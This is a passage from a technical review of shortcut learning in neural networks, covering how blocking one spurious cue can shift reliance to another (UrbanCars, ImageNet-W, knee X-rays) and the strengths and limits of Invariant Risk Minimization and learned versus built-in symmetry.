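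Blocking the first shortcut shifts the classifier's reliance to the second. In the unblocked classifier, reversing the second shortcut changes the prediction for 23% of training inputs, and reversing the intended feature changes it for 14%. With the first shortcut blocked, these figures become 100% and 0%, which is relocation by the definition used here. The weights on the second shortcut and the intended feature are still 2.20 and 1.39, so comparing only the weights would miss the change.

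Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this kind of model with any number of shortcuts and proves that blocking more of them never lowers accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of shortcut values on which the model does worst. The example is consistent with this theorem, even though blocking the first shortcut lowers average accuracy from 65% to 50%. The worst group there is the one in which both shortcuts disagree with the label, and the classifier gets every such input wrong with or without the block. Whether the block did harm therefore depends on whether a developer cares about average or worst-group accuracy.

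Alavi also shows that a partial block is enough only when the weight on the intended feature exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts. If the intended feature in the example agreed with the label 92% of the time instead of 80%, its weight would be 2.44, which is more than the second shortcut's 2.20. Blocking the first shortcut would then raise accuracy from 71% to 92% when both shortcuts are random. The same block can therefore prevent shortcut learning or move it to another shortcut, depending on whether the intended feature outweighs the shortcuts that remain.

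In one experiment, Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small images with four planted shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating). Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on ordinary test images but 0% on the group of images where it did worst. The animals alone supported only about 73% accuracy. Blocking a shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points on images where that shortcut agreed with the label and an unblocked one disagreed. Blocking all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

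The other experiment used photographs of birds, with the background as a 95% shortcut and a watermark as a 90% shortcut. Alavi started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the birds themselves were a strong cue. Blocking the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Blocking the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Reliance did shift to the remaining shortcut, but the gains in worst-group accuracy were several times larger than the losses.

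### UrbanCars

The phrase in Alavi's title refers to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of composite photographs, to test whether methods for removing one shortcut make others worse. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background, and a second object on the right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car type in 95% of images (alleys for urban cars, forest roads for country cars), and so does the second object (fire hydrants for urban cars, cows for country cars). Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the second object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

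Ordinary accuracy is the average accuracy across these four groups, weighted by their frequency in training. Li and colleagues then report three gaps, each the accuracy on one group minus ordinary accuracy. The background gap uses images where only the background is misleading, the object gap uses images where only the object is misleading, and the combined gap uses images where both are.

| Method | Combined gap | Background gap | Object gap | Ordinary accuracy |
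|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −69.2 | −15.3 | −11.2 | 97.6 |
| Mixup | −61.8 | −12.6 | −9.3 | 98.3 |
| CutMix | −86.5 | −45.0 | −4.8 | 96.6 |
| EIIL, one-epoch reference | −44.9 | −4.2 | −24.7 | 95.5 |
| EIIL, two-epoch reference | −49.6 | −21.5 | −6.8 | 95.5 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | −56.5 | −4.2 | −26.9 | 96.0 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | −54.9 | −31.4 | −0.5 | 95.7 |
| SUBG, object labels | −62.4 | −60.2 | +2.5 | 93.1 |
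| GroupDRO, both labels | −16.4 | −10.9 | −3.6 | 91.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −5.9 | −2.1 | −2.7 | 96.7 |

Mixup and CutMix are general augmentations that combine pairs of training images. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, and SUBG resamples the data to balance the groups. Both need labels that mark the shortcut in each training image. With labels for one shortcut, they nearly closed the gap for that shortcut but widened the gap for the other, in one case fourfold.

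EIIL infers those labels from the mistakes of a reference model after brief ordinary training, and its results depend on how long that training lasts. After one epoch, or pass through the data, the reference model relied mostly on the background, so EIIL corrected for the background and the object gap grew. After two epochs, the reference model relied on the object about as much as the background, and the background gap grew instead.

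The combined gap supports a less pessimistic reading. On images where both cues were misleading, every method in the table except CutMix did better than ordinary training. That fits Alavi's theorem about the worst group.

The published figures can also be compared with the "both random" column of the worked example. If all four groups were equally common, ordinary training would score about 74%. GroupDRO with labels for one shortcut would score between 74% and 75%, because its gains on some groups were roughly offset by losses on others. SUBG with only object labels would score about 64%, ten points below ordinary training, but DI with only background labels would reach about 83%. Blocking one of two shortcuts can therefore backfire in real networks, but the result depends heavily on the method used.

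### A watermark in ImageNet

Researchers planted the shortcuts in UrbanCars, but Li and colleagues also found an unintended one in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they came from the websites of carton factories. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. When the researchers added a similar watermark to every validation image, creating a test set called ImageNet-W, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 points.

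Li and colleagues measured reliance on the watermark partly by the carton gap, the rise in accuracy on images of cartons when the watermark appears. The gap was 40 points for ResNet-50. Style-transfer training repaints each image with the texture of a painting, so texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a carton gap of 52 points. Li and colleagues suggest that repainting leaves the watermark as visible as before, or even makes it stand out more.

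This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase from 40 to 52 points amounts to six images. The watermark also reduced the style-transfer model's overall accuracy by less, 17.3 points against 26.7, although that model started from a lower accuracy of 60.1%. The watermark seems to have become more useful for recognising cartons without becoming more disruptive elsewhere.

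Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble, in which the developer chooses one augmentation for each known shortcut, such as swapping backgrounds or overlaying watermarks. A shared network extracts features, and a separate final layer learns from each type of augmented image. Another classifier estimates which type of change a test image contains and weights the final layers accordingly. Separate layers help because one augmentation can interfere with another, as style transfer does with the watermark. The method nearly closed all three UrbanCars gaps. On ImageNet, it cut the carton gap from 30 points to 10 in a comparison that trained only the final layers, and it improved every other shortcut measure.

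The developer has to know how many shortcuts there are and of what type. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, loosens this requirement. It measures how much each edit in a pool of candidates changes the model's output, retrains on images with the influential cues randomised, and repeats until no edit has an unusual effect. One version uses the model's mistakes to propose candidates. On UrbanCars it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%, but it had a library of exact edits that already included the right ones. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, generated edits gave no improvement.

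### Knee X-rays and hidden cues

Medical images contain many cues that nobody has listed. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a study by Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, who trained models on knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis research project. The models predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, although the predictions had no medical basis. They used confounders such as differences between X-ray machines and markers from clinical sites.

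The researchers tried to remove these confounders but had only marginal success because the models learned other hidden patterns. A model could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. According to Hill, a model blocked from one cue "will instead learn another it previously ignored."

The shortcut was replaced by others in a real dataset, but the conditions favoured that result. If a knee contains no sign of beer drinking, there is no intended feature to learn, so any accuracy above chance has to come from a shortcut. The study shows how many substitute shortcuts a set of X-rays can contain. It doesn't show whether a model trained to detect arthritis would rely on another confounder or on the joint if one shortcut were blocked.

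Substitutes are also hard to find in advance. When several shortcuts predict the same label, changing one may have no visible effect because the others outweigh it. Alavi planted eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images and tested whether randomising any one of them changed the network's predicted label. In three of five runs, this test detected none of them. Measuring the change in the network's score instead revealed all eight. A test for relocation can miss cues in the same way if it records only whether the predicted label changes.

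### Augmentations that promote another cue

Data augmentation can strengthen a shortcut that the developer wasn't thinking about. One example is random cropping, a standard step in training image classifiers, which cuts out a random part of each photograph and enlarges it. This teaches a network to tolerate changes in position and size, but crops can be as small as 8% of the image and may show an animal's fur without its outline.

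Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how random cropping affects shape bias, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50's shape bias was 28.4% after training on central crops and 19.5% after training on random crops. The three other networks they tested showed the same pattern. Random crops also raised ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the model that relied more on texture.

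The same study also tested quarter turns, which form a symmetry group. Cropping doesn't, because a second crop can't undo the first. Training with quarter turns left shape bias almost unchanged, at 19.4%. It seems to have neither prevented shortcut learning nor moved it between shape and texture, which is unsurprising because turning a picture leaves both intact.

Something similar happens in contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels. The network receives two altered copies of one image and has to match them among copies of other images. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) study feature suppression, in which a network uses some features that are useful for this task and discards others. They prove, for an idealised case, that the standard loss can reach its minimum whether or not the network keeps a given feature,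 so better training can't be relied on to prevent feature suppression.

In one experiment, each image had a colour, a shape and a texture, with ten possible values for each. Networks trained on easy comparisons represented colour well but shape and texture badly. When the researchers made the comparisons harder, by concentrating on images that were difficult for the network to tell apart, the networks represented shape and texture better and colour worse. They argue that such images tend to share the features the network already uses, so it can separate them only with new features, and training on many such comparisons removes the old ones.

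This trade helps if the later task is to recognise shapes and hurts if it is to sort by colour. Robinson and colleagues' remedy avoids much of the trade by altering the network's internal representations to remove whatever features it currently uses. The network then trains on both the original and altered representations, so training rewards it for keeping old features while learning new ones. This reduced suppression and improved results on ordinary photographs and medical images.

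Shortcuts are replaced in a different way in text. Counterfactually augmented data consists of examples that people have edited just enough to change the correct label. One common task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, then "the two children are eating" follows, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. The unedited words are the same in both versions, so a model should learn that they don't determine the label.

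But some of those words do matter. Changing "two" to "three" would also make the sentence false, but a model that has seen only edited verbs may learn to ignore numbers. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested this by training models on one type of edit and evaluating them on others, with 1,400 examples in each training set. Compared with training on ordinary data, training on inserted words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation and from 75.2% to 67.8% on single-word replacements.

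Here the augmentation weakened parts of the intended feature, which is arguably worse than moving to another shortcut. Joshi and He also found that the edited data strengthened two known shortcuts, negation words and the overlap of words between the two sentences. But on a second dataset, training on single-word replacements raised accuracy on every other type of edit they tested. Accuracy on text from a different source also rose as the training data covered more types of edit. The 2020 paper *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* cites earlier experiments in which classifiers trained on such data generalised well to new domains. Narrow edits seem to be the main problem, and wider coverage helps, as it does in Alavi's model.

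### Blocks that do not shift reliance

Two methods tested on UrbanCars reduced reliance on some shortcuts without making others worse, though neither solved the problem. Mixup slightly narrowed all three gaps (background, object and combined). Spectral decoupling, which penalizes the size of a network's outputs, cut the object gap from 11.2 to 3.6 points and the combined gap from 69.2 to 36.1, but barely changed the background gap.

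The effects of several fixes can also add up. Hermann and colleagues started from the ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 19.5% and added colour distortion, blur and noise in turn. Shape bias rose with each addition, reaching 36.1%. Larger minimum crops, stronger augmentation and longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches, where texture is of little use, rose from 22.4% to 30.5%. This gain on a shifted test counts as prevention, though ordinary accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

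*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a 2026 benchmark, tested mitigation methods on data in which the training correlation between a shortcut and the label was reversed. On artificial digit images, the methods made little difference when that correlation was 85% or weaker, but at 98% the best improved AUC by 25 to 30 points. Results on chest X-rays varied more. These gains are large, but a test that changes only the blocked cue cannot rule out a switch to another shortcut, as the stars and moons example showed.

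A more basic objection is that a network may already learn the intended feature in ordinary training, even if its final decisions rely on a shortcut. Hermann and colleagues recovered more shape information from their networks' later layers than the networks' classifications reflected. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, conclude that shortcuts are encoded mostly in shallow layers and that the intended feature is lost mostly in deep ones. If the feature is present somewhere in the network, a developer may only need to change how the last layer uses it.

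Alavi tested this by retraining only the last layer of each network on edited images, with the other layers frozen. For the pretrained bird classifier, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. For the cat and dog classifier, which had been trained from scratch on data full of shortcuts, worst-group accuracy reached only 19.0%, against about 71% for full retraining. That network had never learned to represent the animals well, so a new last layer had little to use.

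## The case for learning invariance from several environments

An engineer can build rotation invariance into a network because we know exactly how rotation changes a molecule's coordinates. But nobody can write down how a photograph's pixels change when the scene changes from a pasture to a beach. That change doesn't correspond to any known symmetry, and neither do watermarks, hospital tokens or the habits of individual chemists. On the inferred-invariance view, an algorithm should therefore learn what to ignore from how the data vary.

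In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) distinguish known invariances, which architectures and data augmentation enforce, from unknown ones, which IRM looks for. In their example, green pasture appears in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. The difference is a clue that pasture is a shortcut, and pooling the photographs discards that clue. They point out that the same thing happened with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled together digits from different writers and so lost the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

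The idea comes from research on causation. Suppose exposure to a toxin (X₁) causes an illness of severity Y, which in turn causes a symptom (X₂):

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Exposure (X₁) also has variance σ², and σ² differs between environments. Regressing Y on exposure alone, which is its cause, gives a weight of 1 in every environment. Regressing Y on both variables gives weights that change with σ², 1/(σ² + 1) for exposure and σ²/(σ² + 1) for the symptom. If σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, the symptom's weight is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. In a new environment where σ² is 0.1, the weight should be only 0.09, so a model trained on both variables in the first two environments will do badly there.

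Stability alone does not identify the label's direct causes, however. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, a set of features has a stable relation to the label exactly when it contains all the label's direct causes and nothing that the label influences. Many sets can meet this description, and the smallest is the set of direct causes.

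### The IRM objective

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w, which turns the features into an output. Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The objective is:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other predictor w̄ gives a lower Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ)

The first line is ordinary training, with each environment counted equally. The second line is the test for invariance. A representation fails if freezing it and retraining the predictor on one hospital's data alone lowers the loss, because the features then relate to illness differently in that hospital. If every hospital had the same share of sick patients, a representation that discards everything would pass, since the same constant guess would be best in all of them. The first line is there to rule out such useless solutions.

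This problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a training problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖gradient of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1‖² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. The gradient measures how the loss in one environment would change if every prediction there were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no such rescaling would reduce that loss. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

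### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a version of MNIST to which they had added colour as a shortcut. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so digit shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Each digit is red or green, and its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% at test.

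Write the label and both cues as +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The best weight on a single cue is then its rate of agreement minus its rate of disagreement:

| Cue | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

If a model outputs c times a cue whose best weight is b, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is c·(c − b). For colour with the compromise weight c = 0.7, this gradient is −0.07 in the first environment and 0.07 in the second. For shape with c = 0.5, it is zero in both. The colour model has the lower ordinary loss, 0.51 against 0.75 summed over the two environments, but its penalty, the sum of the squared gradients, is 0.0098. The shape model therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective once the penalty weight λ exceeds about 24.5.

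Reweighting the environments would not have the same effect. Colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the two training sets, so it always predicts the label better than shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that training for the worst environment, as GroupDRO does with groups, amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses.

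The published accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible model that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1's accuracy came within about six percentage points of that of a model given no colour information, although nothing in its training identified colour as the shortcut. IRMv1 prevented shortcut learning here, but there was no second shortcut for the model to learn instead.

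The result also depended on information that a developer would not have. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that λ and other settings for IRMv1 in the 2019 experiment were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment. In one comparison in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), Chen, Zhou and colleagues chose models by accuracy on the training environments. IRMv1 then scored 9.9% when colour was reversed at test, against 10.0% for ordinary training. Choosing models this way favours those that use colour, because using colour raises training accuracy.

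### How many environments are enough?

Two environments exposed the colour shortcut because colour is a single cue. With more cues, a model can combine several unstable shortcuts into one that looks stable.

Suppose two hospitals each have two shortcuts for detecting a disease, a scanner mark and the patient's position. Each shortcut produces a reading equal to its strength times the label (+1 or −1), plus independent noise of variance 1. The intended feature has a strength of 1 at every hospital.

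| Cue | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner mark | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Position | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum of the two | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Intended feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each shortcut varies between hospitals A and B, so IRM would reject either one alone. Their sum has the same strength and noise in both hospitals, so IRM accepts it. The best classifier that uses the sum and the intended feature is 99% accurate in hospitals A and B, compared with 84% for the intended feature alone. IRM selects this classifier because its loss is lower, but its accuracy is 7% in the new hospital, where both shortcuts reverse.

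A third training hospital where both shortcuts had a strength of 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would be weaker there. No other combination of the two shortcuts would pass in all three hospitals.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general rule for data of this kind. If the observed data are a linear mixture of the underlying features, IRM is guaranteed to find the intended predictor only when there are more environments than dimensions in which the shortcuts vary. Otherwise, a predictor that also uses shortcuts satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the intended one. If those shortcuts are strong enough, even a predictor that uses only shortcuts can have a lower training loss.

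Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a guarantee that needed many environments, but they noted that two were often enough in their experiments. This fits the theorem for Coloured MNIST, where the shortcut has one dimension. The backgrounds of photographs vary in far more ways than any developer has environments, so on this analysis IRM should usually fail on them. But the theorem concerns shortcuts that vary independently. If most of the variation between hospitals came from the type of scanner, a few hospitals might be enough.

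The non-linear case is worse, as Rosenfeld and colleagues show by constructing a model that uses only the intended features on inputs close to the training environments and the ordinary-training solution everywhere else. High-dimensional data from one environment lie almost entirely within a certain distance of their average, so the switch affects almost no training inputs. With 1,000 shortcut dimensions and one choice of the theorem's parameters, it affects at most one in about 37 trillion. The IRM penalty is then practically zero, and no realistic training set could distinguish this model from one that always uses only the intended features. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every input is handled by the ordinary-training solution, so the model behaves as if it had been trained without IRM. If the shortcuts reverse there, it can be wrong more than 97% of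 the time.

This proof shows that a bad solution exists but does not show that training will find it. To reach that solution, a network would have to learn a rather contrived rule, which the networks in the Coloured MNIST experiment evidently did not learn. Still, the proof removes the guarantee that made IRM attractive. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend it to several alternatives to IRM and conclude that these methods do not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in the non-linear case.

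### What IRMv1 fails to check

The full IRM objective compares every possible predictor, but IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the outputs would help. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor that uses a shortcut can therefore pass IRMv1's check, even in a version of Coloured MNIST with two bits of input, one for shape and one for colour.

In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees 80% of the time in the first training environment, 75% in the second and 10% at test. Full IRM finds the predictor that uses only shape. The version with the weaker check, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, finds a different one:

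| Inputs | Model's output | Average label, first environment | Average label, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues indicate +1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Shape indicates +1, colour −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Full IRM rejects this model because inputs with an output of 0.29 have different average labels in the two environments. The weaker check accepts it because no rescaling of the outputs would reduce the loss in either environment. In each one, the outputs are slightly too high when the cues agree and much too low when they disagree, and the two errors cancel because the cues agree on most inputs.

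The penalty increases reliance on colour here. Ordinary training gives shape a weight of 0.69 and colour 0.25, while the weaker version of IRM gives them 0.63 and 0.33. Test loss is 0.28 for ordinary training, 0.38 for the weaker version and 0.18 for full IRM. Adding more training environments does not change these results, as long as colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time in each.

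All three models still classify every input by shape and differ only in confidence, so the failure in this example worsens the loss but not the accuracy. Trained networks also did somewhat better than the theory predicts. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with coloured digits, IRMv1 performed about as well as ordinary training, though the predicted failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

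Full IRM also has the weakness of requiring exact equality between environments. In one example, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in three environments. Kamath and colleagues then alter the rates slightly, as random sampling would, to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%. The best weights on shape become 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. No single weight is optimal in all three environments, so the exact constraint rules out the intended feature too, leaving only a model that always outputs zero.

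IRMv1 tolerates such noise if λ is moderate. With a weight of 0.5 on shape, the squared gradients in this example sum to only 0.000051, and the model beats the zero model until λ reaches roughly 7,000. A developer must therefore set λ high enough to reject colour but low enough to keep shape. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to do this without test data.

IRM can choose badly between two stable cues even with unlimited data and the full objective. Kamath and colleagues describe one cue with a loss of 0.47 in every environment and another with a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ depends on the environment. The best weight for each cue is the same in every environment, so both satisfy IRM's invariance constraint. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second cue because its training loss is lower, but that cue has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

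### Repairs and what they assume

Coloured MNIST also has wrong labels on a quarter of its images, which is unusual and helps IRM. In most datasets labelled by people, the intended feature determines the label almost completely, as a cow's shape does whatever field it stands in. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report that IRM does no better than ordinary training on a version of Coloured MNIST in which the digit contains all the information the image holds about the label.

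Their explanation starts with a task that has two inputs, the intended feature and a shortcut, each 0 or 1. The label always equals the intended feature, and the shortcut usually matches it. A linear classifier that gives the intended feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0.9 makes no mistakes in any training environment, because the intended feature always outweighs the shortcut. No classifier can do better in any of these environments, so this one satisfies IRM's constraint. Even infinitely many such environments would not help. But if the shortcut takes the value 3 at test, it can outweigh the intended feature.

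To fix this, Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck to IRM, a constraint that favours representations that keep less information about the input. A classifier needs to keep only one bit to use the intended feature and more if it also uses the shortcut, so the bottleneck removes the shortcut. They prove that, for linear classification, IRM with this constraint generalizes whether the intended feature determines the label fully or only partly.

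The guarantee assumes that the intended features take the same range of values at test as in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee success on this kind of task. In drug discovery, this would rule out a guarantee for molecules whose relevant chemical features lie outside the training range, which are often the ones chemists care about. The bottleneck also cannot rule out a one-bit shortcut that predicts the label perfectly in every environment, because such a shortcut would satisfy the constraint as well as the intended feature does.

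Pareto IRM addresses the gap that Kamath and colleagues found. It adds a second penalty, taken from V-REx, on the variance of the loss across environments. This penalty favours shape in the two-bit example, because the predictor that uses only shape has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, while the bad solution has losses of 0.15 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues prove that the two penalties together recover the same invariant predictors as full IRM, but only for this two-bit family of problems. Their method also adjusts the balance between the loss and the penalties during training, because a fixed balance can make the desired solution unreachable.

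| Method | Original Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | Kamath variant, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Pareto IRM | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 72.2% | 86.5% |

Most of the improvement over IRMv1 comes from the variance penalty, since V-REx alone does nearly as well as Pareto IRM. That penalty assumes the intended predictor is about equally accurate in every environment. This assumption fails in the toxin example. Predicting illness from exposure is correct in both environments, but the squared error is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so the variance penalty would penalize the correct predictor.

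Chen and colleagues also propose choosing between trained models by their penalties as well as their accuracy. In the comparison where colour was reversed at test, this raised IRMv1's accuracy from 9.9% to 24.2%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Shortcuts that never vary

All these methods rely on the shortcut changing between training environments. Suppose colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training sets of Coloured MNIST. The best weight on colour would be 0.7 in both, so the IRMv1 penalty for using it would be zero, and colour would give a lower loss than shape. Both environments would have the same distribution, so IRM would give the same answer as ordinary training.

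*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a linear model with normally distributed features, no amount of data is enough to identify the intended features if the shortcuts relate to the label in the same way in every environment. The same limit follows from the definition in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026), which counts any signal with a consistent direction across all environments as causal.

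A rotation-invariant network ignores orientation even if every molecule in every environment has the same convenient alignment, whereas IRM would accept orientation as a cue in that case. But IRM can reject a hospital token, which built-in symmetry can't do. Neither approach helps with a cue that is constant across environments and unaffected by any known symmetry. The traces of decoy selection in the DUD-E data may be an example, since its makers used one general procedure to pick decoys for all 102 proteins.

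Much then depends on who divides the data and how. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset at random produces environments with no useful differences, while splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest. An algorithm can propose the split, but EIIL's results on UrbanCars showed that the choice of split can decide which shortcut the model drops. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, avoids the problem by constructing training sets in which the strength of the shortcut varies. This is a fair test of IRM, but it requires knowing the shortcut in advance, and the main argument for IRM was that people often don't know it.

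Seven years after helping to propose IRM, Lopez-Paz still defends the principle in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). The paper argues that a claim should be trusted because it holds across independent sources, not because it is frequent in one. A false statement about a country's capital could appear a million times in a training set and still conflict with every encyclopedia. But Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training "was limited", and agrees with the philosopher Federica Russo that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments. Part of the difficulty, Lopez-Paz argues, is that a label carries only a few bits of information and is weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

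Zhou and colleagues advise measuring how much the environments differ before blaming the algorithm. Their theory implies that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. In one class of problems, halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of examples needed. In simulations, the algorithm identified 20% of the intended features when the difference was 0.1 on their scale and 100% when it was 0.6. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of examples tenfold raised the share from 70% to 100%.

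They also show that finding the invariant features may take too much computation even when the data contain enough information. They construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a reasonable number of examples, but that no fast algorithm can solve if a related search problem is hard, as they assume it is. This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply when, for example, simple correlations are enough to identify which features vary between environments, as they are for the colours in Coloured MNIST.

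Their own Coloured MNIST experiment compares the value of varied data with the value of IRM. The figures are accuracies on the worst group:

| Difference between training environments | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 61% |
| Large | 76% | 84% |

The theory does not explain IRM's seven-point lead when the environments do not differ, so some of its advantage probably has another source. Varied environments improved ordinary training by 22 points, about three times the gain from switching to IRM. This may be because colour is a less reliable cue in the pooled data when its relation to the label varies widely, so even a method that ignores environments would rely on it less.

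## The case for leaving symmetry to data and scale

Supporters of the scale view also rely on varied data, even for symmetries that people already know. They argue that a network trained on enough molecules in enough orientations will learn that orientation doesn't affect a molecule's energy, so nobody has to restrict the network's design.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that general methods win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. For example, massive search beat chess programs based on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go 20 years later. Sutton includes symmetries among the things developers should leave a system to discover. But he also says that modern vision networks, which outperform hand-designed methods, still use convolution and "certain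 kinds of invariances", and he doesn't explain why these are acceptable.

In atomic modeling, *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* makes a narrower case. It treats building in each symmetry as a practical choice that depends on how much the constraint adds to computing time and reduces flexibility, how hard the symmetry is to learn, and how easily users can correct any remaining error.

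### Which symmetries a network can learn

On this account, a model can learn rotations from data, because about 20,000 orientations cover the sphere finely enough. Inversion, which reflects every atom through a central point, needs only one extra copy of each structure. Reorderings of the atoms are much harder to cover, because an atom's 30 neighbours can be listed in 30! ways, or about 3 × 10³². Translations of an isolated molecule are impossible to cover, because the molecule could be anywhere in space.

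Most "unconstrained" potentials therefore still have translation and permutation symmetry built in. The dispute is mainly about rotation and energy conservation.

Building rotation symmetry into a network can require a lot of computation. Many equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings with features of increasing angular order L, where a higher L captures finer directional detail. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the computation needed for the simplest way of combining these features grows as L⁶, so doubling L multiplies it by 64. Faster methods reduce this to L³, but developers still rarely go above L = 4.

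This cap can make a correct symmetry harmful. Abbott and colleagues trained models on a single structure of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. The models predicted parts of the Hamiltonian, a matrix that describes the electrons' energies, with angular orders up to 6. When an equivariant model called MACE had to build high orders out of lower ones, it fitted the training structure but often did no better on new structures than predicting zero. Unconstrained models of similar size generalized at every order, except for the smallest one with a standard output layer. A MACE model with a high enough cap also succeeded, so the truncation caused the failure, not the symmetry itself. But the smallest unconstrained model ran 1.7 times as fast as an untruncated MACE model of the same size.

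### What AlphaFold 3 left out

AlphaFold 2 assembled proteins from rigid frames attached to the amino acids and from the angles of their side chains. Its training also penalized chemically implausible structures. AlphaFold 3 instead uses diffusion to predict atomic coordinates directly. The network learns to remove noise from atomic positions, then repeatedly removes noise from random positions to produce a structure.

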